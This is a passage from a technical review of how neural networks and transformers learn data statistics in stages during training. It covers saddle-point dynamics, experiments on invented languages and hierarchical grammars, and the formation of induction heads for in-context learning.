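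In their trigram experiment, plateaus appeared far from the ideal limit. Each sequence had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, so each possible pair of adjacent tokens occurred, on average, only slightly more than once per sequence. Both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens. During the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the plateau ended as one shifted its attention further back. The model was trained with Adam, so plateaus are not limited to plain gradient descent.

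### How small embeddings delay richer statistics

Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when a network starts with unusually small weights. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) study the embeddings and describe the data using what they call signatures. A token's zeroth-order signature is the distribution of the correct answer when that token appears in the input. The first-order signature also includes one other input token, the second-order signature includes two, and so on. In next-token prediction, the current token's zeroth-order signature is its bigram statistics.

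Yao and colleagues' basic model adds up the embeddings of the input tokens, applies a nonlinear function and computes logits. They approximate the function by a polynomial, which splits the gradient for an embedding into one term per signature. The term that involves m other tokens contains at least m additional embedding factors. If the starting weights have a typical size of d^(−γ), where d is the dimension, this term starts at about d^(−mγ) times the size of the zeroth-order term. For d = 256 and γ = 0.8, that is about 1 per cent with one context token and 0.01 per cent with two. They assume that γ is greater than 0.5, so the starting weights are smaller than the common choice of 1/√d.

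As the embeddings grow, the higher-order terms catch up with the lower-order ones. Under the conditions Yao and colleagues assume for late training, all orders contribute on a similar scale, and the highest contributes most. These results cover the beginning and end of the process but not the timing of the steps between.

In a task that required adding two numbers, the embeddings first lined up in numerical order. This matches the zeroth-order signatures, since neighbouring numbers lead to similar sums. Odd and even numbers separated later, as the first-order signature predicts.

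Simple statistics can be useless for learning modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Suppose the inputs run from 1 to 20 and the divisor is 5. Every remainder is then equally likely whatever the first number is, so all the numbers have the same zeroth-order signature. In one such task, the early embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction, and the model made no progress until they separated. When Yao and colleagues varied the divisor, learning slowed dramatically for 4, 5, 10 and 20, which all divide 20 exactly, and the model took thousands of passes through the data to reach 95 per cent accuracy. Fixed random embeddings did better early on than trainable ones because they kept the numbers distinct from the start.

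Yao and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.7 billion weights on 36 billion tokens of text and followed the embeddings of the 200 most frequent tokens. They correlated the similarity between tokens' embeddings with the similarity between their next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from near zero, peaked early and then declined to a stable level above zero. This fits an early period dominated by bigram statistics.

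The evidence that first-order statistics arrive later is weaker. Yao and colleagues fitted a projection of these statistics to the embeddings at each stage and tested it on held-out tokens. The error fell early and stayed low. But first-order statistics include much of the bigram information, so the low error does not show when the additional context began to shape the embeddings.

### How attention can learn in cycles

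*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows embeddings and attention together in a one-layer transformer with no residual connection or feedforward part. Attention averages the embeddings, and the output matrix turns the average into logits. In the paper's invented language, one token is common and the others are rare. The next token repeats the current one with a fixed probability, and otherwise is drawn at random according to the overall token frequencies.

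All the weights start close to zero, which is a saddle point: the gradient is zero there, but the loss falls in some directions. Near a saddle point, movement in such a direction grows exponentially from whatever small displacement is present. If the displacement has size ε, leaving takes a time proportional to ln(1/ε). Chen and colleagues describe training as a sequence of these departures:

1. The embeddings and the output matrix grow along one direction, which the token frequencies determine. Attention stays nearly even because its gradient is zero at the starting point. The model approaches a second saddle point, where it predicts the overall frequencies after every token.
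2. The query and key matrices now reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Attention concentrates on the common token, which Chen and colleagues call focus.
3. The change in attention makes the embeddings of common and rare tokens diverge. The rare tokens then attend less to the common one, which is the dilution of the title.
4. The model still treats the rare tokens alike. If their frequencies were exactly equal, training could stall. A small difference δ between them opens a new direction for the embeddings, in which growth proceeds at a rate proportional to δ.

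The calculation for the last step covers a vocabulary of three tokens. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the cycle then repeats for the less common tokens. In a simulation with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, the lengths of the embeddings did shrink and grow again in successive rounds. Attention to the most common token rose between about steps 350 and 550, and then the other tokens attended to it less.

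Chen and colleagues also trained the same simplified model on real text, using TinyStories and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In one WikiText example, attention from the word "continue" started out diffuse, moved to the very common whitespace token, and became diffuse again before settling on "continue" itself. They saw a similar sequence on TinyStories. These results come from a few selected tokens in a model with one layer and one head, so they support the cycle only in a limited setting. The embeddings of the most common tokens also sometimes shrank, although the theory predicts this for the rarer ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to differences between batches.

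### Where the predictions agree

| Theory | Order | Timing | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks (Saxe and colleagues) | Stronger modes first | About (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀) for each mode | S-shaped rises, with plateaus if the strengths differ enough |
| Near-stationary k-grams (*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*) | Not determined by the theorem | No prediction | Slow learning near each k-gram solution |
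| Context staircase (Yao and colleagues) | Simple statistics before those with more context tokens | No times between the early and late stages | No fixed shape; higher orders gain influence as the weights grow |
| Focus and dilution (Chen and colleagues) | Overall frequencies, then common tokens, then rarer ones | Proportional to ln(1/ε) near a saddle point; longer when rare tokens have similar frequencies | Long waits followed by exponential growth |

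The theories that predict an order broadly agree that simple or common regularities come first, but they measure simplicity differently. The linear theory would place a strong mode early even if it involves a long context. The staircase theory ranks statistics by the number of tokens involved, so it would place the same regularity late. Language in which short patterns are also the strong ones can't be used to test one theory against the other.

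They also appear to disagree about whether models learn overall frequencies before bigrams, largely because the models differ in design. In the transformer that Chen and colleagues study, attention spread evenly over a long text gives every position nearly the same average, so at first the model can learn little except frequencies. A residual connection also carries the current token's embedding directly to the output. Yao and colleagues show that this path's contribution to the embedding's gradient depends on which tokens follow the current one, so bigram statistics can influence the embeddings from the start of training.

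In both the linear theory and the saddle-point theory, smaller starting weights delay learning, and the delay grows logarithmically as the weights shrink. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 delays half-learning from 1.04 to 1.90 for the strong mode and from 3.45 to 6.91 for the weak one. Each mode still takes the same time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, but the drops look more abrupt because the plateaus before them are longer.

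### What could smooth the stages away

Larger starting weights shorten the delay before a network learns a mode. If both modes in the example begin at u₀ = 0.1, the network has learned about a third of the weak mode by the time it has learned 90 per cent of the strong one, and the plateau disappears. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks trained on images of handwritten digits learned faster when their starting matrices gave every mode a strength of about 1 than when the starting strength was 0.001.

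Whether attention learns in stages depends on both the size of the heads' weights and whether the heads differ at the start. In a study cited by *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, a related model whose heads attended to different earlier positions from the beginning did not learn in stages.

In these theories, as long as the learning rate remains small, doubling it halves the number of steps to every transition, so the weak mode still takes 3.3 times as long as the strong one. Curves plotted against the number of steps are compressed but keep their shape. A rate that changes during training can stretch or shorten individual plateaus. With large steps, the equations no longer apply, and batch noise may move the weights away from a saddle point sooner.

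The total loss can fall smoothly even when the model learns each pattern abruptly. Suppose the example also contains modes with strengths 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. They reach half strength at times 1.17, 1.33, 1.56, 1.90 and 2.44, which fills the gap between the original two modes. The total loss then declines without a clear plateau, although each mode still follows an S-shaped curve. Ordinary text contains many patterns of different strengths, so a smooth average loss does not rule out sudden learning of particular ones. To detect it, researchers have to track the loss on individual tokens or the model's predictions after chosen contexts.

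## Experiments on invented languages

Researchers who design the grammar themselves know its probabilities, so they can compare a model's predictions with them at every stage of learning. In ordinary text, nobody knows the best possible loss, and a word's category, meaning and frequency are hard to separate.

This approach predates the transformer. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in short sentences he generated from templates. He represented each word with an arbitrary code. When he averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the averages by similarity, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. He analysed the network after training, so this result does not show which distinction the network learned first.

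*Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) describes the order in which a recurrent network learned the structure of an invented language. The network predicted the next letter in strings from a finite-state grammar. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, and following an arrow adds its letter to the string. The same letter appeared on several arrows, and the letters that could come next depended on which arrow had been followed. The network first learned which letters could follow the current one anywhere in the grammar, then began to use the letter before that, and later used more distant ones. By the end of training, its hidden states were grouped largely by the point the string had reached in the diagram.

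### Ninety-two sentences about plants and animals

Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, tested whether the theory of deep linear networks also describes a transformer. Each of their 92 training sentences combines one of eight items (such as "robin" or "pine"), one of four relations (such as "can" or "has") and one of 36 completions (such as "fly"). "Robin can" has three valid completions ("fly", "move" and "grow"), each with probability 1/3. Because of such uncertainty across the training set, the lowest possible average loss is about 1.12 nats per sentence, compared with 3.58 for guessing uniformly among the 36 completions.

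The loss can be divided into two parts. The first depends on the total probability that the model gives to completions that fit the relation, and the second on the correct completion's share of that total. Suppose that after "robin has" the model gives a total probability of 0.8 to the completions that can follow "has", including 0.2 to "wings". If "wings" comes next, the first part is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and the second is −ln(0.2/0.8) = 1.39. Their sum is the usual loss, −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

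The first part fell quickly, to about 0.06 per sentence once the model had learned how common each completion is after each relation. For example, "grow" follows "can" more often than "sing" does. The second part was still about 2.04 at that point, and it fell slowly towards 1.12 as the model began to take the item into account.

Information about the relation and the item reaches the output by different paths. The relation is the current word, so its embedding reaches the output through the residual connection, and only the embedding and output matrices have to change. The item is one word earlier, so its information must also pass through the attention head, which makes a path of four matrices. The head's attention stayed almost evenly divided between the two words throughout, because each sentence contained only one item and there was no need to select among several. A reduced model with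 attention fixed at one half and no feedforward part had nearly the same loss curves.

The linear theory predicts that the model will learn a pattern later if its path is longer. But the pattern the model learned first was also the strongest in the data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of strength from the effect of path length.

In the slow phase, when the model learned what depends on the item, it learned broad distinctions before finer ones. Jones and McClelland split the data into modes, as Saxe and colleagues had done, and measured how much of each mode the model's outputs contained during training. The mode that separates plants from animals came before those that mainly separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and the one that separates oak from pine came later. Stronger modes rose earlier and more steeply, as the theory predicts, even though this model has a softmax,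 attention and cross-entropy loss. The model also made a temporary error of the kind the theory predicts. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, but the probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose at first and fell only when the mode separating pine from oak began to grow.

To check realism, Jones and McClelland compared the similarities among their eight item embeddings with those among the same words' embeddings in ten large language models. The average correlation was 0.73, based on only 28 word pairs. Because the comparison uses finished models, it supports a resemblance in what the models learned but not in the order in which they learned it.

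### Categories inside categories

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott built a language that makes broad and narrow categories easier to compare. Every string has a core of four tokens, one each from categories M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category contains 40 tokens. N, P and Q each split into two halves of 20, and the halves have to match, so an N₁ token is followed by P₁ and Q₁ tokens. The halves of P and Q split again into quarters of 10, which also have to match. An unrelated token at the beginning or end of each string prevents the model from relying on fixed positions.

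The language has 170 tokens, and the loss when predicting the Q token depends on how much of this structure a model uses:

| What the model knows about the Q token | Possible tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 170 | 5.14 |
| It belongs to Q (global category) | 40 | 3.69 |
| Which half of Q (middle category) | 20 | 3.00 |
| Which quarter of Q (local category) | 10 | 2.30 |

In one run, the embeddings of P and Q tokens formed two separate clusters by step 24,000, with no visible structure inside them. The middle categories were visible by step 69,000 and the local ones by step 134,000.

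To check that this order was not specific to one run, the researchers trained 100 models with different seeds and tested them on strings that had not appeared in training. They measured probability mass, the total probability that a model assigns to all the tokens in a category. The mass on the correct global category approached 1 first, followed by the correct middle category and then the correct local one.

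The nesting of the categories partly guarantees this result. Every token in the correct quarter also belongs to the correct half, so the mass on the quarter can never exceed the mass on the half. If the models had learned the quarters first, all three curves would have risen together. The gaps between the curves therefore show a stage at which the models had learned the broad category but not the narrow one, although no result could have shown the reverse order. Fairer measures of the two distinctions would be the correct half's share of the mass on Q and the correct quarter's share of the mass on its half. Both shares start at about 0.5 and can rise in either order.

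Individual predictions show the broad stage more directly. At step 15,000, one model was given a string that only tokens from one of the four quarters of Q could complete. It ranked all 40 Q tokens above every other token, but mixed the four quarters together, so some impossible continuations ranked above correct ones.

The linear theory offers a reason for this order. The M, N and P tokens all indicate that a Q is coming, N and P both indicate the half, and only P indicates the quarter. If all three contribute equally to the prediction, the corresponding modes have strengths in the ratio √3 : √2 : 1. This ratio does not depend on the order in which M, N and P appear. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott tried all six orders, with Q always last and ten models for each order, and saw the same sequence every time.

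The ratio predicts the times less well. If the time to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, the three levels should take times in the ratio 1 : 1.2 : 1.7, but the clusters became visible at times in the ratio 1 : 2.9 : 5.6. The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs, whereas here the halves of N and P always match. Each embedding has only four numbers, which leaves little room for eight local categories and may have delayed the finer distinctions.

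The experiment had no word pieces, so it does not establish the paper's further inference that language models cannot learn to assemble word pieces into words before they learn grammar. Pieces of the same word are adjacent and often strongly correlated, so a model might well learn to combine them early.

### A pattern that serves as context

Categories of single tokens are only one kind of structure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, tested whether a model can learn which tokens go with a whole pattern. They used a masked language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.

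Each sequence has seven tokens, most of them random noise. Some sequences contain a three-token pattern, either BAA or ABA, in which each letter stands for any of the 20 tokens in its category. An M token accompanies BAA and an N token accompanies ABA. Since both patterns contain two A's and one B, counting which categories occur in the same sequence cannot distinguish M from N. The researchers added sequences to make M and N statistically independent. Each occurs in 40 per cent of the 800,000 sequences, and they occur together in 16 per cent.

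They also made a control language by replacing every BAA with ABA. M and N then accompany the same pattern, so the data give no reason to separate them.

The main model had eight layers, and the researchers saved 501 checkpoints over 100,000 steps. They examined the value vectors that the first layer computes for each token before any attention. The vectors for A and B had separated by step 4,000, while those for M and N still formed one cluster. M and N had separated by step 39,200. In the control run, A and B separated, but M and N still had not after 1.5 million steps. In a smaller and a larger model, the pairs separated in the same order as in the main model.

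In a second test, the researchers hid the tokens on either side of an adjacent B and A. If an M appears elsewhere in the sequence, the pattern must be BAA, so the hidden A comes after the visible pair. If an N appears instead, the hidden A comes before the pair. Across 100 models with different seeds, the average probability of an A in the correct place approached 1, even for combinations of tokens that the models had never seen. The models began to learn the contexts as soon as they detected the patterns, although they were generally further ahead with the patterns. The two stages therefore overlapped more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they say that the patterns consistently come before their contexts.

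A model could also distinguish M from N by the order of neighbouring tokens, without representing either pattern as a unit. An M can come directly before a B, because BAA begins with B, but never directly before an A, and the reverse is true for N. The control language removes this difference too, so it cannot rule out this simpler explanation. The test with hidden tokens is more demanding, because the model has to combine the M or N with the visible B and A.

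Either way, the fact that the model separates M and N late is consistent with it learning stronger regularities first. If all positions are equally likely, an M comes directly before a B in about 4 per cent of the sequences, while 40 per cent contain one of the patterns.

### What a two-dimensional picture can distort

In both experiments, the researchers used two-dimensional pictures to identify the steps at which clusters appeared. They made the pictures with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each vector, here to two numbers, and then reconstruct it. The original vectors had 4 numbers in the study of nested categories and 32 in the main masked model.

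An autoencoder can hide a real separation. It is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, so it tends to keep large differences and discard small ones. Suppose several groups of tokens lie 10 units apart in two directions, and each group splits into two halves that lie 1 unit apart in a third. The autoencoder can discard the third direction with little reconstruction error. The halves will then overlap in the picture, though a classifier given the original vectors could separate them perfectly. A model may therefore have distinguished the local categories well before step 134,000.

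Distances in the picture can also mislead. Four clusters can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, at the corners of a tetrahedron, but not in two. If the picture places them at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs are 1.41 times as far apart as the neighbouring pairs, so some clusters look more closely related than others. An autoencoder can also bend and stretch the space, so the distance between two clusters in the picture does not measure how different the categories are.

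Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott used a single autoencoder for the vectors from all the checkpoints, so that successive frames share the same coordinates. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate autoencoder to each model, used it for the whole run, and warn against comparing orientations, scales or distances between the resulting pictures. Distances between categories in the original vectors, or the accuracy of a classifier that reads them, would give more reliable dates. Probability mass avoids the problem altogether because it measures the model's predictions.

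### Grammars with hidden levels

In human languages, words form phrases, and phrases form larger phrases. A context-free grammar describes this nesting with production rules, which each replace one symbol with a string of symbols. It generates a sentence by starting from a root symbol and applying rules until only tokens remain. The replaced symbols form a tree above the sentence, but the model receives only the tokens.

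The Random Hierarchy Model is a family of such grammars with rules chosen at random. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it by four numbers. The tree has L levels of rules, each level has v possible symbols, each symbol has m alternative rules, and each rule produces a group of s symbols on the level below. Two different symbols never produce the same group, so each group determines the symbol that produced it. With L = 4, v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, every sentence has 16 tokens, and 64 of the 256 possible pairs are valid at each level.

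A model can discover the hidden symbols through correlations. If a hidden symbol X can become either ab or cd, both pairs have the same correlations with the tokens around them, so grouping pairs with matching correlations recovers X. The model can then treat X as a token and repeat the procedure one level up. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) bases its theory of learning on an algorithm of this kind. The theory's prediction of how much data a network needs held for several architectures, but in a task with labelled sentences rather than next-token prediction. The paper does not derive the algorithm from gradient descent.

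Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated that the correlation between two tokens in these grammars falls as a power law with the distance between them. A small training set contains too few examples to distinguish a weak correlation from chance, so a model trained on it can use only nearby context. With a larger set, the model can detect correlations over longer distances and represent hidden symbols higher in the tree.

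This result concerns the amount of data. It also describes the order in which a model learns during training if the model keeps receiving new sentences, but not necessarily if it sees the same ones repeatedly. Doshi and colleagues also cite Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2025), who tracked transformers during training and found that the models learned correlations over successively larger scales.

### How a transformer learns to parse

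In the original Random Hierarchy Model, every tree has the same shape, so the boundaries between phrases always fall in the same places. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies a version in which a rule can produce either two or three symbols. The model then has to work out where each phrase begins and ends.

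The inside–outside algorithm solves this problem exactly when the grammar is known. For example, let the root become XY or YX, let X become ab or ba, and let Y become aa or bb, with all choices equally likely. Suppose a sentence begins aba and its fourth and last token is missing.

1. The inside pass works upwards. For each stretch of text, it calculates the probability that a given hidden symbol would produce it. The first pair, ab, has probability 1/2 under X and 0 under Y.
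2. The outside pass works downwards and uses the rest of the sentence to weigh each hidden symbol. An X on the left requires a Y on the right. The right-hand Y therefore gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, for the root's choice of XY and X's choice of ab, while a right-hand X gets 0.
3. A Y that begins with a must be aa, so the missing token is a.

Based on the preceding token alone, a and b would have been equally likely. When phrases vary in length, the inside pass adds up the probabilities of all the ways to divide each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass then gives little or no weight to phrases that look plausible on their own but do not fit the rest of the sentence.

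Parley used a grammar with three levels and eight symbols at each level. Each symbol has two rules that produce pairs and 16 that produce triples, and both lengths are equally likely. The transformers had to predict the last token of each sentence. Parley tested them only on sentences built entirely from triples, which make up about one in 8,000 training sentences. There are around 10¹⁶ such sentences, so a model cannot do well by memorising them.

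The loss fell in stages. The table gives the checkpoint that Parley chose to represent each one.

| Training step | What the predictions use |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | The two preceding tokens, without knowing whether the last phrase is a pair or a triple |
| 16,384 | The two preceding tokens, with the knowledge that they belong to a triple |
| 262,144 | The rules of the two lowest levels |
| 2,097,152 | All three levels |

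At the earliest stage, the model cannot distinguish a final triple abc from a pair bc that happens to follow an a. The loss is then 1.21 nats by Parley's approximation, compared with 2.08 for uniform guessing. Identifying the phrase as a triple would reduce the loss by about 0.52 nats. The model can do this by identifying the three tokens before the final phrase as a triple, because two valid triples in a row at the end of a sentence are unlikely to occur by chance.

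To check this explanation, Parley trained probes to read hidden symbols from the transformer's internal vectors at the four checkpoints. The symbol above the second-to-last triple became readable by the second stage, and an earlier symbol on the same level by the third. A symbol from the level above, which covers the first nine tokens, became readable only in the final stage. Each symbol thus became readable at the stage that requires it.

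More layers also contributed to the prediction as training went on. In the earliest stage, only the first few layers improved it. In fully trained models with 6 or 12 layers, the highest of the three symbols became readable around the middle of the network, and the later layers gradually refined the prediction of the last token. This resembles an inside pass followed by an outside pass. Models that Parley trained only on sentences made of triples, where the phrase boundaries are fixed, did not divide the computation this way. Three layers were enough for those sentences, but three-layer models never reached the best possible loss on sentences with varying trees.

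The loss values and the probes fit the inside–outside account well, but the evidence is indirect. A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it, and Parley did not report removing the hidden symbols to test whether the predictions got worse. The experiments also used a single grammar and trained the models only on the last token of each sentence.

### Broad categories first or local rules first?

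Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott conclude that transformers learn the most abstract patterns first and local ones later. In the Random Hierarchy Model, learning moves from local rules to abstract symbols. "Local" and "abstract" mean different things in the two findings, so they don't directly contradict each other.

The experiments on nested categories and on the Random Hierarchy Model use "local" in different senses, so neither tests the other's claim. In the language of nested categories, a local category is a narrow one. The P token directly before Q is enough to determine all three levels, so they do not differ in how far back the model has to look. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a local rule links nearby tokens, and the model has to infer an abstract symbol from a long stretch of text. Because the rules are random, the grammar has no built-in families of similar tokens that could serve as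 broad categories.

The experiment by Jones and McClelland shows both local-first and broad-first learning. Their model learned to use the adjacent word before it learned to use the more distant one. When it then learned to use the items, it separated plants from animals before it separated oak from pine.

Correlation strength could explain all of these results. Broad categories often produce strong correlations because many examples and several cues support them. Nearby tokens tend to be more strongly correlated than distant ones, so distance may matter mainly because it affects correlation strength. Parley gives this explanation for the stages in the hierarchical grammar. The explanation also fits a difference within a single level. The rules for triples have more alternatives than the rules for pairs, so their correlations are weaker and models need more data to learn them.

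Factors other than correlation strength could also explain the order in which a model learns correlations. Those between adjacent tokens may come first because the path between the tokens through the model is shorter. In a hierarchical grammar, a model may also have to recognise lower-level symbols before the ones above them, however strong the higher-level correlation is. In the existing experiments, these explanations mostly predict the same learning order.

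A modified language could separate them. Suppose the possible answers form two groups, each with two halves. A distant token indicates the correct group with probability q. A nearer token indicates which half of each group is allowed, but not which group is correct. There are four kinds of nearer token, one for each combination of halves. The broad distinction between groups now depends on the distant token, and the narrow distinction between halves depends on the nearer one.

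If the two kinds of cue token are equally numerous, the linear theory gives the broad distinction a strength proportional to 2q − 1 and each narrow one a strength proportional to 0.71. The narrow ones are weaker than a perfectly reliable broad cue because each matters only when its own group comes up. The strengths are equal at q ≈ 0.85, so two versions of the language, one on each side of this value, give different predictions:

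| What decides the order | Learned first at q = 0.95 | Learned first at q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Groups | Halves |
| Breadth | Groups | Groups |
| Distance | Halves | Halves |

Placing a neutral token directly before the answer would force both cues to pass through attention. If the nearer cue then lost its advantage, that would suggest the advantage came from the length of its path through the model rather than its distance in the text.

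Language models trained on sentences from the Random Hierarchy Model learn high-level symbols late, possibly only because they have to infer them from lower-level ones. A researcher could test this by adding a token to the start of each sentence that reveals one of its high-level symbols. If the language model used the token early in training, the usual delay would come from having to infer the symbol rather than from the symbol's place in the hierarchy.

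## Experiments on statistics that change from text to text

A model can store the rules of a fixed grammar in its weights because the same rules hold in every training text. Other regularities hold only within a single text. In a news story about someone named Okonkwo, "onkwo" nearly always comes after "Ok", though it rarely does in other training texts. To predict the name when it appears again, a model has to use the earlier part of the story.

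A variant of the three-token language shows how much a model can gain from the statistics of the current text. Suppose that b follows a with probability 0.8 in half of the texts and 0.2 in the other half, and that c follows a the rest of the time. Over the whole corpus, b and c follow a equally often, so a model that uses only the corpus bigrams has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 after every a. A model that counts what followed the earlier a's in the current text can get close to 0.500. Its counts become more reliable as the text goes on, so its loss falls between the beginning of a text and the end. This improvement is one common meaning of in-context learning.

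### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Suppose the text so far is cadba. The letter a has occurred once before, and d came after it. An induction head predicts d again, with the help of another attention head in an earlier layer:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It adds a transformed copy of that token's embedding to the residual stream, as a record of the previous token.
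2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the current token, a. It computes its keys from the records of previous tokens. Only position 3 has a record of an a, so nearly all the attention goes there.
3. The value at position 3 comes from that position's own token, d. The output matrix turns this value into a higher logit for d.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
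|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | a | d | b | a |
| Record of the previous token | none | c | a | d | b |
| Attention from position 5 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 |

The same weights would continue a pattern of any other two letters, even a pair that never occurred in training. One standard attention layer cannot do this, because without the previous-token head, position 3 holds only the letter d and its place in the sequence, and nothing there matches a query for the letter a.

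If the current token has occurred several times, the head can divide its attention among the tokens that followed it, which reproduces the in-context bigram estimate.

### The claim that these heads form suddenly

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in trained two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and claimed that these heads form within a short window. The researchers identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where corpus statistics don't help predict the next token. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th.

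In every model with more than one layer, most of the in-context learning appeared early and quickly. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the training loss showed a small bump. Barez and colleagues place these changes between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens.

Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time. When they altered the architecture in a way that changed when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning changed to match. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. They consider the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and they call the overall case preliminary and indirect.

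The window varies between models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that, in models with about a billion active weights, the induction circuit formed after about 6 billion tokens on one corpus and 20 billion on another.

### A new Markov chain for every sequence

Ordinary text mixes corpus statistics with in-context statistics. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) removed the corpus statistics by generating each training sequence from its own Markov chain. They drew each chain's next-token probabilities at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely, so a fixed bigram table predicts no better than uniform guessing.

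Most of the chains had two or three symbols, and the sequences were 100 tokens long. The transformer had two attention layers, no feedforward layers and vectors of 16 numbers. A training run took less than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

For this task, one can calculate the best possible prediction from the text alone. If the current symbol i has already been followed by another token Nᵢ times, and by j on cᵢⱼ of those occasions, the estimate for j is

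(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where k is the number of symbols. At the end of the earlier example sequence, cbaabcab, this gives a and c a probability of 2/5 each, and b 1/5. Plain counting would give b zero, which is too confident after two observations. Edelman and colleagues call this the bigram strategy. The unigram strategy uses only the symbol frequencies in the sequence so far.

To find out which strategy a model resembled during training, they compared its predictions with those of each strategy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a strategy assigns probabilities q and the model assigns p, the divergence is

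D = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that, after reading cbaabcab, a model predicts the next symbol using only how often each symbol has appeared, giving 3/8 for a, 3/8 for b and 1/4 for c.

| Strategy | Probabilities of a, b, c | Divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.017 |
| Unigram | 0.375, 0.375, 0.250 | 0 |
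| Bigram | 0.400, 0.200, 0.400 | 0.088 |

The divergence compares whole distributions, so it can distinguish models that happen to have the same loss.

The transformer began with nearly uniform predictions, and its loss soon dropped as it came close to the unigram strategy. The loss then improved only slightly during a long plateau before dropping again, almost to the best possible value. Around this second drop, the divergence from the bigram strategy fell while the divergence from the unigram strategy rose. Both drops occurred with all ten seeds, though the length of the plateau varied.

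The attention patterns fit this account. Attention was close to uniform at first. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. A one-layer transformer never got noticeably beyond the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

In a further experiment, the next token depended on the two before it. A model with three heads per layer passed through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages. These stages fit the proof that solutions using too few preceding tokens are near-stationary. In the first version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues reported that models with one head per layer could not improve on bigrams. The later version cites work showing that one head can be enough with longer training, so the apparent limit was partly due to stopping training too soon.

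### Evidence that the simpler solution causes delay

A model might need the unigram solution as a stepping stone, or the solution might hold it back. Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the chains. In some, every symbol is equally common in the long run, so symbol frequencies are of no use. These are the chains whose table of probabilities has columns as well as rows that sum to one, for example:

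| Current token | Next a | Next b | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

They trained some models only on chains like this one. For others, they added sequences in which the next token did not depend on the current one, which made the unigram strategy correct. These made up a quarter of the mixture. Both groups saw the same number of the original chains, so the second group had more training in total, but it still took longer to converge when tested on the original distribution.

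The first version of the paper reports a series of intermediate mixtures. The less useful the symbol frequencies were, the sooner the models learned the bigrams. The models had no long plateau when there was no unigram signal.

This is good evidence that a reward for using frequencies slows learning in this task, but it does not show that the unigram solution causes the whole plateau. With eight symbols and 100-token sequences, the unigram strategy was so close to uniform guessing that the unigram stage was not visible, yet a plateau still preceded the final drop. Most of the main experiments also used a single seed.

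The paper's theory doesn't explain the delay either. It covers a reduced model with a matrix W, which matches symbols in the second layer, and a list of weights v, which determines how far back the first layer attends. If both start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes only W, because the gradient for v contains W, which is still zero. The new W combines a part that matches identical symbols, as an induction head needs, with a uniform part that produces the unigram solution. At the second step, v begins to favour the previous token. The uniform part of W doesn't affect the gradient for v at this step, so in this calculation it neither helps nor hinders the first layer.

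The reduced model did predict that, on the way to the solution, the first layer also attends more to tokens three or five places back than to those two or four back, and the transformers showed the same odd pattern. A likely reason is that some two-symbol chains mostly repeat symbols and others mostly alternate. Attending three places back favors the right prediction in both kinds of chain, but attending two places back favors the wrong one when symbols alternate.

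### Fixed and changing bigrams in the same text

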